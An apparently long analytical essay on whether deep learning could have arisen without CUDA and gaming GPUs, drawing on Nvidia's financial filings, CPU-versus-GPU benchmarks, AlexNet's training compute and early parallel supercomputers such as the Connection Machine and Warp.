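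Without CUDA, there seems to be around a nine in ten chance that some C-like way of programming gaming cards would have existed by 2010, since AMD actually had most of one by then. There is perhaps a one in three chance that it would have been as good as CUDA was in 2010, with a tuned matrix library and a course at the local university. These are guesses, but the gap between them matters. The likeliest version of a world without CUDA has the same fast, cheap cards, with worse tools that arrive a year or two later. A patient group could still have trained deep networks on them, and probably could have done so even with shaders.

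The strict form of Case B is therefore quite unlikely, because it requires ATI, Microsoft and several universities to fail or lose interest, as well as Nvidia. But a rival might well have stopped paying for the software during three years of falling downloads.

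## Who paid for the chips?

Nvidia kept paying for CUDA through three years of falling downloads, and its accounts show roughly where the money came from.

### Nvidia's income

Nvidia's *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator for the twelve months to 31 January 2010, divides the company into four businesses. The GPU business sold mostly GeForce chips for desktop and laptop PCs. The professional business sold Quadro cards for engineers' and designers' workstations, and Tesla cards for scientific computing. A third business made the support chips that connect a PC's components, and a fourth made mobile chips and collected royalties on game consoles.

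Nvidia's GPU business brought in $1.91 billion in fiscal 2009 and $1.76 billion in fiscal 2010, a little over half of the company's revenue in both years. Its professional business brought in about half a billion dollars in fiscal 2010. That included Tesla, which Nvidia did not report separately, but much of it came from workstation products.

The claim that gamers paid for the chips is therefore roughly right. Gamers were the buyers who cared about speed, but PC buyers in general paid for the chips, including laptop owners who may not have played demanding games. In fiscal 2010, sales of laptop GPUs fell by about 31%, while sales of desktop GPUs rose by 1%.

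Research spending rose in the years after CUDA's release, even as sales fell. The table gives both for each year in billions of dollars, with research spending calculated from the percentages of revenue in the filing.

| Fiscal year, ending in January | Revenue | Research and development | Research as share of revenue | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.10 | 0.69 | 16.9% | 0.84 |
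| 2009 | 3.42 | 0.86 | 25.0% | –0.07 |
| 2010 | 3.33 | 0.91 | 27.3% | –0.10 |

Nvidia spent another $633 million on research and development in the nine months to October 2010, according to its *Q3'11 Form 10Q*, bringing the total to about $3.1 billion in just under four years. That money paid for everything the company was developing, including the mobile chips, so CUDA must have cost less. Ben Gilbert's "many billions" for the new architecture can only be right if it counts most of the company's research, including graphics.

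### One design at two prices

The GTX 580, the card that trained AlexNet, went on sale in November 2010 at $499. Krizhevsky's group used a version with twice the standard memory, which cost somewhat more. A year earlier Nvidia had announced two Tesla cards with the first version of the same Fermi chip, the C2050 at $2,499 and the C2070, with more memory, at $3,999.

The GTX 580 was cheaper than the C2050 and also faster for neural networks. Its peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic was about 1,580 billion FLOP/s, compared with about 1,030 billion for the C2050, because Nvidia ran the Tesla chip more slowly and with some of its units switched off. The gaming card therefore provided nearly eight times as much arithmetic per dollar. Matching AlexNet's two cards would have taken three C2050s, which cost about $7,500 instead of roughly $1,000.

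Scientific customers paid the higher price for better support and for the error correction and full-speed 64-bit arithmetic that gaming cards lacked. Companies often sell one product at two prices this way, by leaving out of the cheaper version a feature that customers who can pay more need.

Neural networks happened to need neither feature, so researchers could pay the same price as gamers. If training had needed 64-bit numbers, a graduate student in 2011 would have had to pay much closer to the price of a Tesla card.

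### Spreading the cost of a design

Most of the cost of an advanced chip comes before the first one is sold. Engineers have to design it, test it and write the software that runs it, and this costs the same whether the company then sells a thousand chips or ten million. Nvidia does not break out the design cost of a generation in these accounts, so the following example uses round guesses:

- Designing one generation costs $500 million, a little over half of Nvidia's research spending in fiscal 2010.
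- Gamers buy 10 million cards of that generation. More than 180 million GPUs could run CUDA by early 2010, or some 55 million for each year since its release. Most of them were cheaper chips than the ones gamers wanted, so 10 million seems reasonable for a generation.
- Scientific buyers take 50,000 cards.
- Making and delivering a card costs $250, whoever buys it.
- One company does everything and makes no profit. In reality card makers and shops took a share of the $499.

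If only gamers buy the card, each one has to cover $50 of the design cost, and the company breaks even at $300. If only scientists buy it, each one has to cover $10,000, and the break-even price is $10,250. Selling to both groups lowers the gamers' share by only 25 cents per card.

The design cost is a guess that could easily be off by a factor of two, so the table also gives the break-even price for half and double that cost. The middle row shows a scientific market four times as large.

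| Cards sold | Design costs $250 million | Design costs $500 million | Design costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $5,250 | $10,250 | $20,250 |
| 200,000 | $1,500 | $2,750 | $5,250 |
| 10 million | $275 | $300 | $350 |

Design adds little to the price of a chip made for gamers but makes up nearly the whole price of one made for scientists. The planned $200 price of the chip for Stanford's Merrimac supercomputer left out design, so it was a poor guide to what such a chip would cost to buy.

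The example is also too favorable to the scientists' case, because it assumes that all 50,000 would still buy at $10,250. If half of them dropped out, the price for the rest would rise to $20,250, and more would drop out. At the actual C2050 price, the company would have about $2,250 per card left for the design after paying to make it. Selling 50,000 cards would cover less than a quarter of the $500 million, and the company would have to sell about 222,000 to cover all of it.

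One reply is that a company selling only to scientists would have designed something cheaper. If the design had cost $50 million, 50,000 buyers could have had their cards for $1,250 each. That is fair, but the chip would have been smaller and slower, probably made with an older manufacturing process, and the company would have had to find another $50 million for each new generation. Stanford's Imagine chip, which had an eighth of the speed of a gaming chip of its day, gives some idea of what a small budget could do.

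The better reply is that engineers, designers and film studios would also have bought GPUs in Case A, the world with no mass market for 3D games. Nvidia writes that its professional business generally had higher profit margins than the company as a whole. If half of that business's roughly $500 million in yearly revenue was left after manufacturing, two years of sales would pay for the $500 million design, with nothing left for sales staff or profit. So the professional market might barely have supported one large GPU design every few years. It is less clear that the market would have been that big without gaming cards, since gamers had largely covered the design cost of the chips that Quadro customers bought.

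Even in this more hopeful version of Case A, the cards sell for thousands of dollars. There is probably enough money to build a fast parallel chip, but there is no $500 card, and Branwen's argument about trial and error depends on one.

### Who paid for the CUDA circuits?

Nvidia put the circuits that CUDA needed into its whole line of GPUs. A student with a mid-range GeForce had a programmable parallel computer, whatever the reason for buying it, and could later run the same programs on a Tesla. Nvidia could instead have made a separate chip for scientists and left those circuits out of its gaming chips, but sales of the scientific chip would then have had to cover its design cost. The table shows what would have resulted.

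Because of this choice, every chip carried extra silicon that most owners never used. Nvidia spent about $2.15 billion making what it sold in fiscal 2010 (64.6% of revenue). If the computing circuits added 5% to that, they cost about $107 million that year, or about $2 per chip across 55 million chips. The cost would have been several times higher for a big chip like the GTX 580's, but still a small part of the price.

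Gamers may not have paid all of what is usually called their subsidy to scientists. Card buyers compared frame rates, and ATI was selling fast cards with less extra circuitry for computing. Within weeks of the release of ATI's Radeon HD 4800 series in the summer of 2008, Nvidia cut the GTX 280 from $649 to $499. A company facing that kind of competition can't simply add the cost of CUDA to its prices, so some of it must have come out of Nvidia's profit.

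Nvidia's accounts are loosely consistent with this. The company kept 45.6% of its revenue after manufacturing costs in fiscal 2008 and 34.3% in fiscal 2009. About half of the fall came from a $189 million charge for faulty laptop chips. Price cuts, the recession and the larger chips could explain the rest, but the filing doesn't give enough detail to separate their effects. So gamers paid for most of the design, and Nvidia's shareholders probably paid for a good part of the circuits that gamers didn't use.

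In his March 2026 keynote, Huang claimed that CUDA took most of Nvidia's profits. A rough estimate fits that claim fairly well for the recession years and badly for the first years. If CUDA took a third of all research spending (a generous guess) and added 5% to manufacturing costs (also a guess), it would have cost about $340 million in fiscal 2008, its first full year on the market. That is 29% of the profit Nvidia would have made without it. On the same assumptions, it would have cost about $410 million in fiscal 2010, or 75% of the profit without it, leaving aside that year's one-off charges.

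He added that the company couldn't afford it at the time. The bet was expensive, but his claim looks exaggerated, because by January 2010 Nvidia had spent $1.46 billion buying back its own shares and still held $1.73 billion in cash and securities.

In the same speech, Huang called GeForce the company's greatest marketing campaign, aimed at people too young to buy a card themselves. "Your parents paid for you to be NVIDIA customers," he said, according to NVIDIA's transcript, until the children grew up to be computer scientists and became proper customers. He is unlikely to have planned this in 1999, but many researchers did come to own the hardware this way.

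### What investors thought

According to a New Yorker passage quoted in Understanding AI, "Wall Street reacted with dismay" to CUDA, and Nvidia's shares had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008. Board members worried that the low price would attract corporate raiders. The shares did fall, but that is poor evidence that investors were reacting to CUDA.

According to Nvidia's annual report, $100 invested in its shares in January 2005 was worth $275 in January 2007, two months after CUDA's announcement, and $327 a year later. Any dismay among investors did not stop the shares from rising 19% over that year, while an index of American chip makers fell 7%.

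Over the following year, to January 2009, the $100 fell from $327 to $101, a loss of 69%, while the chip index lost 40%. Something specific to Nvidia must account for the difference, and the obvious candidate is its announcement on 2 July 2008 that weak packaging material was making some of its laptop chips fail. It lowered its sales forecast at the same time. That quarter, before the worst of the financial crisis, the shares traded as high as $25.35 and as low as $10.70. In September, shareholders sued over the announcement.

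One-off charges also explain the two years of losses. Without the charge for faulty laptop chips, Nvidia would have had an operating profit of about $119 million in fiscal 2009. Without a further charge for the same fault and the cost of buying back employees' stock options, it would have made about $137 million in fiscal 2010. Both profits are small compared with the $836 million it made in fiscal 2008, partly because of heavy research spending, and investors could reasonably have wanted Nvidia to spend less on research. But judging by these figures, the recession and the faulty chips caused most of the fall in profits, and CUDA was only an irritation to shareholders.

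The worry about raiders was more serious. Nvidia's shares fell to a low of $5.75 in the winter of 2008–09. With about 548 million shares, the company was worth $3.2 billion, and it held $1.26 billion in cash and securities. A buyer could in effect have bought the business for about $1.9 billion, roughly what Nvidia was spending on research every two years. A new owner who wanted quick profits would have looked for cuts in the research budget first, and CUDA had few users to defend it.

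This seems the most likely way for Nvidia to have given up on CUDA. It might have led to a world where nobody improved the cards for anything but games, but it would not have led to Case B, the world of closed gaming cards, because university groups already had the tools and ATI had its own. In fact, Nvidia's shares roughly doubled during 2009, and it made a profit of $253 million in the fiscal year when the GTX 580 went on sale.

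### Windows and cryptocurrency

Gaming cards had a mass market partly because of Microsoft. In October 2026 Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, appeared at a Microsoft product launch with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Huang usually traces AI back through CUDA to GeForce. *英伟达黄仁勋回忆微软Win95往昔* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says he went a step further back at the launch, saying that GeForce would not have existed without Windows.

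Nvidia's first product, the NV1 of 1995, put 2D and 3D graphics on one card at a time when many players needed two. But it sold badly, and because it built objects out of curved surfaces instead of triangles, it didn't fit Direct3D, the part of Microsoft's DirectX software that became a standard for 3D games. For the RIVA 128 of 1997, Nvidia made Direct3D its first priority, and the card sold well. With a shared standard, a studio could write a game once and sell it to owners of many different cards, which made the market larger for everyone who followed the standard.

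Nadella has made the same point from Microsoft's side. In TweakTown's *Microsoft CEO jokes with Jensen Huang that NVIDIA wouldn't exist without gaming*, he doubts that the GPU revolution would have happened without DirectX. Both men were being polite to a business partner, and neither said what would have taken DirectX's place. Other software for 3D graphics existed in the 1990s, and consoles had created a mass market for 3D games without Windows. But if games had stayed on consoles, each console maker would have chosen one chip for several years and decided who could program it. Chips would still have been cheap and plentiful, but they would have improved less often and been harder for a student to use.

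Rella names cryptocurrency miners as a second group of buyers. Bitcoin miners compete to find a number that a fixed scrambling function turns into a result below a certain target. Because there is no shortcut, they try as many numbers as they can, and a GPU can try a great many at once because each attempt is independent. Rella argues that games first made GPUs cheap, powerful and programmable, and that miners' demand then pushed chip makers to compete on speed and energy efficiency, which benefited machine learning.

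Mining may have helped to pay for the GPUs of the later 2010s, but it can't have paid for AlexNet's. Bitcoin started in January 2009, people began mining it on graphics cards in 2010, and Ethereum, the other currency Rella discusses, launched in 2015. Nvidia had announced Fermi, the design AlexNet's GPUs used, by the end of 2009, before miners were buying cards in any number.

Bitcoin miners probably couldn't have replaced gamers in Case A. They wanted parallel chips, but only to compute one function, and within a few years they had moved from graphics cards to chips that did nothing else. Without gaming cards, they would presumably have gone straight from CPUs to those chips, which can't train neural networks.

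### Who pays now

The proportions have since reversed. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue, or 93%. At that rate, the data-centre business brings in as much in a day and a half as the whole GPU business did in fiscal 2010.

Nvidia no longer publishes the share of its revenue that comes from games. It now puts everything outside data centres under "edge computing", which covers PCs, consoles, workstations, robots, cars and equipment for mobile networks, as PC Gamer's *Another quarter, another quarterly update from Nvidia that doesn't mention gaming* complains. That category brought in $8.2 billion in the latest quarter, so games made up at most 7% of revenue. A year earlier, when Nvidia still reported games separately, they brought in $4.3 billion out of $57.0 billion, according to figures reproduced by Boardroom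 Alpha. That was about three-quarters of revenue outside data centres. If that proportion still holds, games now bring in about 5% of the company's revenue.

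## Could ordinary processors have done the work?

In Case A, the world with no mass market for 3D games, researchers would have had to keep training their networks on CPUs. How much this would have held them back depends on how much slower CPUs were than GPUs, and published figures range from about two times to more than a hundred times slower.

### The Intel comparison

Lee and colleagues at Intel found a gap near the bottom of that range. They chose fourteen programs that suit parallel chips, including matrix multiplication, image filtering, sorting and the pricing of financial options. They ran well-tuned versions of each on the Core i7-960 CPU and the GTX 280 gaming card, and the card was only 2.5 times faster on average. Its biggest lead was in detecting collisions between objects, where its texture circuits helped make it 15 times faster. It was slower than the CPU at sorting and at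 working out the forces between colliding objects.

The most relevant result for neural networks is matrix multiplication. The CPU reached 94 billion FLOP/s, or 92% of its peak, and the card reached 364 billion, or 58% of its peak, so the card was 3.9 times faster. That slightly overstates the card's advantage, because the Intel group left out the time it takes to copy data to the card.

The group blamed the much larger claims partly on unfair comparisons. Some researchers had compared a fast graphics card with a laptop CPU, and many had compared a carefully tuned GPU program with an untuned CPU program. Scherer and Behnke's speed-up of about a hundred times in Bonn fits that description, since they measured it against a single-threaded CPU program.

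Intel had an interest in the answer because, as mrb points out in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, it had no fast GPU to sell. Its own project, Larrabee, was repeatedly delayed. The Intel group also chose an old card, the GTX 280, which Anderson, Catanzaro and colleagues note in *Considerations When Evaluating Microprocessor Platforms* came out 16 months before the CPU, nearly a full generation in the chip industry. They also complain that the Intel group did not describe its test data. One of the fourteen programs multiplies matrices that are mostly zeros, and its speed on a single GPU can vary 35-fold depending on how the programmer stores the numbers.

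mrb's other complaint is that the Intel group ignored price. In 2010 ATI's Radeon HD 5870 cost about $390 and the Core i7-960 about $570, and the Radeon's peak speed was 4.4 times that of the GTX 280. Multiplying these together, mrb gets a card that does 16 times as much work per dollar as the CPU. That is probably too high, since it assumes that all of the Radeon's extra peak speed would show up in real programs.

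Anderson and colleagues criticise the Intel paper but do not dispute its main finding, that a GPU has only a modest advantage over a well-tuned CPU program, and they cite a second group that reached the same conclusion in 2010. They also describe a speech recogniser that its programmers had adapted separately to each kind of chip. Compared with one core of a Core i7, it ran 3.4 times faster on all four cores and 10.5 times faster on a GTX 280, so the GPU was about three times as fast as the whole CPU. Anderson and colleagues argue that programmers can still get speed-ups of 10 to 100 times by redesigning an old single-core program for a GPU. But some of that gain comes from the redesign, and a programmer could get it on a CPU too.

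The objection about the card's age is strongest for AlexNet. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, measured 1,221 billion FLOP/s for matrix multiplication on an overclocked GTX 580. That is 13 times the speed of the Core i7-960, which came out only a year before the GTX 580. CPUs had also improved by 2012, so a fair chip-to-chip ratio during the revival was probably between 4 and 13. That gap is large, but a group with enough money could close it by buying more machines.

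### How much arithmetic AlexNet took

The number of extra machines needed depends on the size of the job. AlexNet's first layer slides 96 grids of weights across the photograph and produces 55 by 55 outputs for each grid, or 290,400 neurons in total. Each neuron takes input from a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which requires 363 multiplications and as many additions. The layer therefore takes 211 million FLOP, the figure that *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) also gives.

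A usual figure for all eight layers is 1.43 billion FLOP per photograph, and You, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ImageNet Training in Minutes*, round it to 1.5 billion. Training triples the work, because of the two further matrix products on the way back. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks trends in AI, multiplies in the same way. So the whole training run took about

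1.43 billion × 3 × 1.2 million photographs × 90 passes = 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The two GTX 580 cards had a combined peak of about 3.2 trillion FLOP/s, so they could have done 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in five and a half days. Krizhevsky's program used about 30% of that.

No program uses all of a chip's peak speed, and the share it uses matters as much as the peak. When OpenAI estimated the computation behind well-known AI systems in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, it assumed that programs typically use 33% of a GPU's peak and 17% of a CPU's. AlexNet's share was close to 33%, but 17% looks low for CPU work that is mostly matrix multiplication, given that the Intel group had reached 92%.

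This seems to be because few people had tuned the CPU programs. In *Omnivore*, Hadjis, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested Caffe, a widely used program for training convolutional networks. It reached 18% of peak speed on a server with one Intel Xeon chip and only 8% on a server with two, compared with 53% on a GPU. They then changed the CPU program's convolution step to process many images in one large matrix product. This used more memory but raised the CPU figures to 56% and 40%. They describe such batching as a textbook optimisation that many of the leading programs had missed.

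That matters for Case A. In reality, people who wanted speed bought graphics cards, so a slow CPU program did little harm. Without the cards, they would have had strong reason to tune the CPU version. It seems fair to estimate AlexNet's training time at both 50% of peak, for a well-tuned program, and 17%, for an ordinary one.

The table does this for three machines. The first is a desktop with the Core i7-960 of 2009, a design Intel introduced in 2008. The second is a good server from 2012 with two eight-core Xeons. Each core ran at 2.6 billion cycles a second and could do 16 FLOP per cycle, twice as many as a core of the i7-960, so the server had a peak of 666 billion FLOP/s. The third is a server from 2014 with two twelve-core Xeons, whose cores could do 32 FLOP per cycle. The last column gives the number of machines that would match AlexNet's training time of five and a half days if the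 work divided perfectly among them.

| Machine | Peak, billion FLOP/s | Time at 50% of peak | Time at 17% of peak | Machines to match the two cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, 2009 | 102 | 3½ months | 10 months | 19 to 56 |
| Server, 2012 | 666 | 16 days | 47 days | 3 to 9 |
| Server, 2014 | 1,920 | 5½ days | 16 days | 1 to 3 |

Training AlexNet with Caffe took 13 days on a server with the same two chips as the third machine, according to a set of Nvidia slides, *Deep Learning on GPUs* (2016). This roughly supports the estimate of 16 days with ordinary software, if the run also made about 90 passes through the photographs. In that case it used 21% of the server's peak.

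Nvidia used the slide to advertise its Tesla M40 cards, four of which did the same job in one day. The "13x faster" figure, which resembles the old claims, compares four GPUs with two CPUs, so one M40 did the work of about six and a half Xeons. That ratio again falls between 4 and 13.

In 2012, a single good server could have trained AlexNet in between two and seven weeks. A student with a 2009 desktop would have needed most of a year, or a summer with excellent software.

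### Many machines on one network

Getting the answer sooner meant spreading one neural network over several machines. This is harder than it looks from the last column of the table, because the machines have to keep exchanging results and an ordinary office network is very slow compared with the chips.

Three years before AlexNet, Krizhevsky trained one layer of a deep belief network on ordinary processors. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes using up to eight machines, each with two dual-core 3 GHz Intel Xeon CPUs. The test layer had 8,000 inputs, 20,000 neurons and 160 million weights, more than twice as many weights as AlexNet. Each machine computed its share of the neurons and sent the results to all the others.

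Doubling the number of machines very nearly doubled the speed. The method worked so well because a neuron in this kind of network is either on or off, so its output takes up a single bit. For every 8,000 training examples, the eight machines sent each other 336 million bytes in total. When the inputs were ordinary 32-bit numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, the total rose to about 2 billion bytes, and doubling the machines helped slightly less. On a small network for handwritten digits, using more than two machines gave no further gain, because there was too little arithmetic to be worth sharing.

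Even so, the big layer needed several minutes for each batch of 8,000 examples. At three minutes a batch, a million examples would take more than six hours. In the same year, Raina's group at Stanford ran a million examples through a layer about a quarter of that size in 29 minutes on one gaming card. By 2010 Krizhevsky was running convolutional networks on GPUs.

Google used CPUs on a much larger scale. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes DistBelief, the software that ran Google's 16,000-core network on stills from YouTube videos. Google chose CPUs partly because GPUs then had less than 6 GB of memory, and a network that did not fit gained little from the GPU's speed.

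DistBelief divided the work in two ways. The first was to split one network across several machines, an approach that Dean and colleagues compare to Krizhevsky's. A speech network with 42 million weights ran fastest on eight machines, where it was only 2.2 times faster than on one, and adding more machines slowed it down. An image network with 1.7 billion weights gained more, running over twelve times faster on 81 machines, because each neuron took input from only a small patch and the machines had less data to exchange.

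The second way was to run many copies of the whole network at once, each on different training examples. A separate group of machines, the parameter server, held the master version of the weights. Each copy fetched the current weights, used a small batch of examples to compute changes to them, sent those changes back, and continued without waiting for the other copies. If a machine crashed, the rest kept going.

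A copy's changes can be out of date by the time they arrive, because other copies have already altered the weights. Dean and colleagues concede that there was little theoretical basis for thinking this was safe, but it worked. They made the method more stable by training a single copy for about ten hours before starting the others, and by giving each weight its own step size, which shrank as the changes to that weight added up.

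With 200 copies, the speech network reached the same accuracy as on a GPU in less than a tenth of the time. This does not show that CPUs were better overall, because Dean's group was looking for the fastest result "regardless of resource requirements" and did not compare costs. According to You and colleagues, a later group found that the same method on 1,600 cores was not much better than one GPU for a fully connected network. The two results are compatible if Google used far more cores.

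Google also used DistBelief to train a network with 1.7 billion weights on the full ImageNet collection of 16 million images in 21,000 categories. The network named the right category more than 15% of the time, which was over 60% better than the best earlier result Dean's group knew of. This result is hard to compare with AlexNet's, because AlexNet had only 1,000 categories to choose from and was allowed five guesses.

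### Three machines instead of a thousand

Coates and colleagues, a Stanford group that included Andrew Ng from the Google project and Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia, set out to do the YouTube experiment cheaply. They built servers with four GTX 680 gaming cards each.

They thought the main problem was communication between machines. A network with 250 million weights takes up a gigabyte. A GPU could work out the changes to those weights in milliseconds per image, but sending them to another machine over ordinary Ethernet took at least eight seconds. So they linked the servers with InfiniBand, a much faster connection used in supercomputers.

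Coates's group trained a network of more than a billion weights in a couple of days on three machines, whereas Google had used 1,000 machines for a few days. Like Google's network, it learned to respond to faces without labeled examples of them. Its best neuron for detecting faces correctly separated pictures with faces from other pictures 88% of the time, compared with 65% for guessing. The group then used all sixteen of its servers to train a network with 11 billion weights, which was slightly worse at detecting faces and cats than the smaller one.

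People usually take the comparison to show that, as Coates and colleagues write, Google's resources were "likely beyond those available to most deep learning researchers". It also suggests that Google's cluster did the job very inefficiently. If each of the 16,000 cores was about as fast as a core of the i7-960, the cluster had a peak of about 400 trillion FLOP/s, while the twelve cards could do about 12 trillion with well-tuned programs. Google had more than thirty times the arithmetic capacity and still took about as long, so nearly all of the cluster's capacity must have gone to waiting, copying or untuned code.

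The 16,000 cores Google used are therefore a poor guide to how many the work required. Google already had the machines and did not need to use them efficiently. In a world without gaming cards, a group with less money would have had to use faster connections between machines and better software. It would probably have needed far fewer cores, but still many more than three machines.

### CPUs after 2012

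The clearest proof that CPUs could produce a landmark result is GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 6.67%, less than half of AlexNet's. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) report in *Going deeper with convolutions* that they trained it on DistBelief using only CPUs. They roughly estimate that a few high-end GPUs could have done it within a week.

GoogLeNet suited a cluster of CPUs much better than AlexNet did. When many copies of a network train at once, each has to send and receive all the weights, so the ideal network does a lot of arithmetic per weight. Yang You and colleagues calculate that AlexNet does about 25 FLOP per weight for each image. GoogLeNet does about 3 billion FLOP per image with a twelfth of AlexNet's weights, or roughly 600 per weight. Szegedy's group says it wanted a network that needed little enough computation for practical use, including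 on phones, and does not mention the cluster as a reason. Still, researchers in Case A would have had a strong motive to find such designs early.

GoogLeNet shows that once somebody had found a recipe, a company could carry it out on ordinary processors. It cannot show that a world without gaming cards would have had the same network in 2014. Its designers relied on AlexNet's example, on dropout and ReLU, and on two years of other people's experiments, many of them on GPUs. They also thank Krizhevsky and Sutskever, who by then worked at Google.

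In 2017, Yang You and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet in 11 minutes on 1,024 Intel Xeon CPUs in Stampede 2, a supercomputer in Texas. Each CPU must have averaged about 850 billion FLOP/s, nearly as much as Krizhevsky's two cards together in 2012.

The chips avoided Google's problem of out-of-date weights by all working on parts of the same batch, then stopping to add up their changes before starting the next batch together. Stopping wastes time unless each chip has plenty to do in between, so the batches have to be very large, in this case 32,000 photographs. Until then, large batches had reduced accuracy. With batches of 4,096 photographs, the older methods got at most 53% of first guesses right, compared with 58% for small batches.

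The remedy was LARS, a method that chooses a separate step size for each layer of the network. With LARS and a change to the network's design, accuracy stayed at 58.6% even with the largest batches. LARS does not depend on GPUs, but Yang You developed it with two colleagues during an internship at Nvidia, and the rules of thumb it improved on came from people training networks on GPUs. With only CPUs, researchers would have needed the idea sooner, and fewer people would have been looking for it.

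### Who could have paid

Google could easily have trained AlexNet in 2012. Even at 3% of its peak speed, which the comparison with Coates's twelve cards suggests is what it achieved, its cluster would have finished in about eleven hours. So hardware didn't keep Google from building AlexNet first. Microsoft was in a similar position. By Hadjis and colleagues' account, its training system, Adam, ran on CPUs, and the system's builders argued that CPUs were more cost-effective.

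A university group could also have afforded a single run. If the 2012 server rented for $2.50 an hour, training AlexNet once would have cost about $1,000 with a well-tuned program and $2,800 with an ordinary one, at most a few times the price of the two gaming cards. The hourly rate is a guess, but it is close to what Amazon charged for such machines.

But Krizhevsky's group could use the cards again. In a year, two cards could train AlexNet 66 times, and that many runs on rented servers would have cost between $64,000 and $190,000. Buying servers would have been cheaper. At $6,000 each (another guess), the three to nine servers needed to match about $1,000 worth of gaming cards would have cost $18,000 to $54,000. A professor with a large grant could have paid for them, and many departments already had clusters that could do the work at night.

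Nine servers in a shared cluster could have tested nine ideas at once, because separate experiments don't need fast connections between servers. But each experiment would still have taken two to seven weeks, so a researcher who used each result to plan the next experiment could have run only eight to 23 a year, compared with the 66 Krizhevsky could have run on two GPUs.

These prices are for 2012. In 2009, when Krizhevsky was connecting dual-core machines and Raina's group was buying gaming cards, the same capacity would have taken dozens of computers. A student whose supervisor already believed in neural networks might have got them. Hinton's group at Toronto and LeCun's at New York University were plausible places for that, but there were very few others.

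A CPU-trained AlexNet would therefore most likely have come from a company, or from one of the few university groups that still worked on neural networks and had a cluster to itself. The company would have needed a reason to run the failed experiments as well as the successful one. In 2012 Google had a reason, which was to improve its speech recognition, though the evidence that neural networks did so came largely from researchers using GPUs.

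## Could supercomputing have supplied the chips?

In Case A, the world with no mass market for 3D games, orders from governments and laboratories might eventually have paid for a cheap parallel chip similar to a GPU. These buyers had been purchasing machines for fast parallel arithmetic since the 1970s.

### Cray and the Connection Machine

In 1976 Cray Research shipped its first computer, the Cray-1, to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. It was a vector machine, so one instruction could process a whole list of numbers. The numbers went through the arithmetic unit in close succession, like cars on an assembly line. The calculations in a neural network layer are almost entirely operations on such lists.

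The Cray-1 cost millions of dollars, but its sustained computing power cost roughly as much per unit as that of the Apple II home computer, according to *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), the National Research Council's report on the state of US supercomputing. A student could buy an Apple II, but no one sold a Cray small enough for a student to afford. Makers of vector machines typically built well under a hundred of each model.

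DARPA tried to change this in 1983 with its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent more than $1 billion over ten years on electronics, artificial intelligence, weapons prototypes and new kinds of computer. One of the companies it supported, Thinking Machines, looks in hindsight like an ideal candidate to supply the chips. Its founder Danny Hillis, a graduate student at MIT's AI laboratory, wanted to build a computer modelled on the brain, with 64,000 simple processors carrying out the same instruction. A GPU works in much the same way, but with smaller groups of processors sharing each instruction.

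According to Taubes's *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (1995), the first Connection Machine, the CM-1, cost $5 million and could not do floating-point arithmetic. Few AI laboratories could afford it and few other scientists wanted it, so the company sold only seven, most of them with DARPA's help. The CM-2 had floating-point units and did better. But DARPA had paid about $55 million toward some 24 machines, covering part or all of the price of each, and this was a fifth of the company's total revenue to date. After the Wall Street Journal reported this in 1991, the subsidies stopped. Thinking Machines lost $17 million the following year and filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

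Taubes blames the managers of Thinking Machines, who among other things signed a ten-year lease at more than four times what a neighbour was paying. Bad management can't be the whole explanation, because the National Research Council reproduces a list of more than forty failed ventures in the same business. The company's revenue was also small. If $55 million was a fifth of it, the total over eight years was about $275 million, less than a third of what Nvidia spent on research in fiscal 2010 alone.

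The design also went out of favour. The computer architect Gordon Bell wrote that builders had abandoned machines whose processors all follow the same instruction, because they suited only a few very large problems (Bell (1992), in *Ultracomputers*). Neural networks would have been one of those problems, but hardly anyone was funding work on them.

### Neural networks on the early parallel machines

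A few people tried. In *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed* (1988), Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues trained networks on Warp, a machine that Carnegie Mellon University developed with DARPA funding and General Electric sold for about $350,000. It had ten processors in a row and a peak speed of 100 million FLOP/s. Their first program stored the weights in the processors' own memories, which limited the network's size and the speed. In the second, nine of the processors each held ten training examples while the weights streamed past, so every weight fetched from the main memory was used for 90 examples. The tenth processor updated the weights. This batching, which neural networks rely on today, kept Warp running at roughly 70% of its peak speed.

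Pomerleau's group used the program to teach ALVINN, a network with 105,084 weights, to follow roads. The network went through about 50,000 simulated pictures 40 times in three and a half hours. ALVINN went on to steer a van that carried its own computers. It was the most successful of these projects, and it ended up needing less hardware. Later versions were small enough to learn on ordinary workstations in about five minutes, from watching a person drive.

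*An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, by Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues at Thinking Machines, describes training a network to restore letters after random values had replaced 30% of their pixels. The network had 65,536 weights, and training took about eleven minutes on a machine with a sixteenth of the full number of processors. From this they estimated that a full CM-2 would train at 40 million weights a second. Their comparison with other computers lists the CM-2 at 180 million weights a second, which is its speed when running a network, but lists Warp's speed when training one.

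The fastest machine was IBM's experimental GF11, built for particle physics calculations. In *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, Witbrock and Zagha (1989) explain that they wanted to use it because training a network to recognise spoken digits took about a week on a Convex C-1, a smaller supercomputer. They collected speeds for a range of machines. The table shows some of them in millions of weights per second, counting each weight once for every training example. Warp's speed is as measured by Pomerleau's group.

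| Machine | Training speed |
|---|---|
| VAX 780 minicomputer | 0.027 |
| Convex C-1 | 1.8 |
| Cray-2 | 7 |
| Warp, ten processors | 17 |
| CM-2, all processors (estimate) | 40 |
| GF11, 356 processors | 901 |

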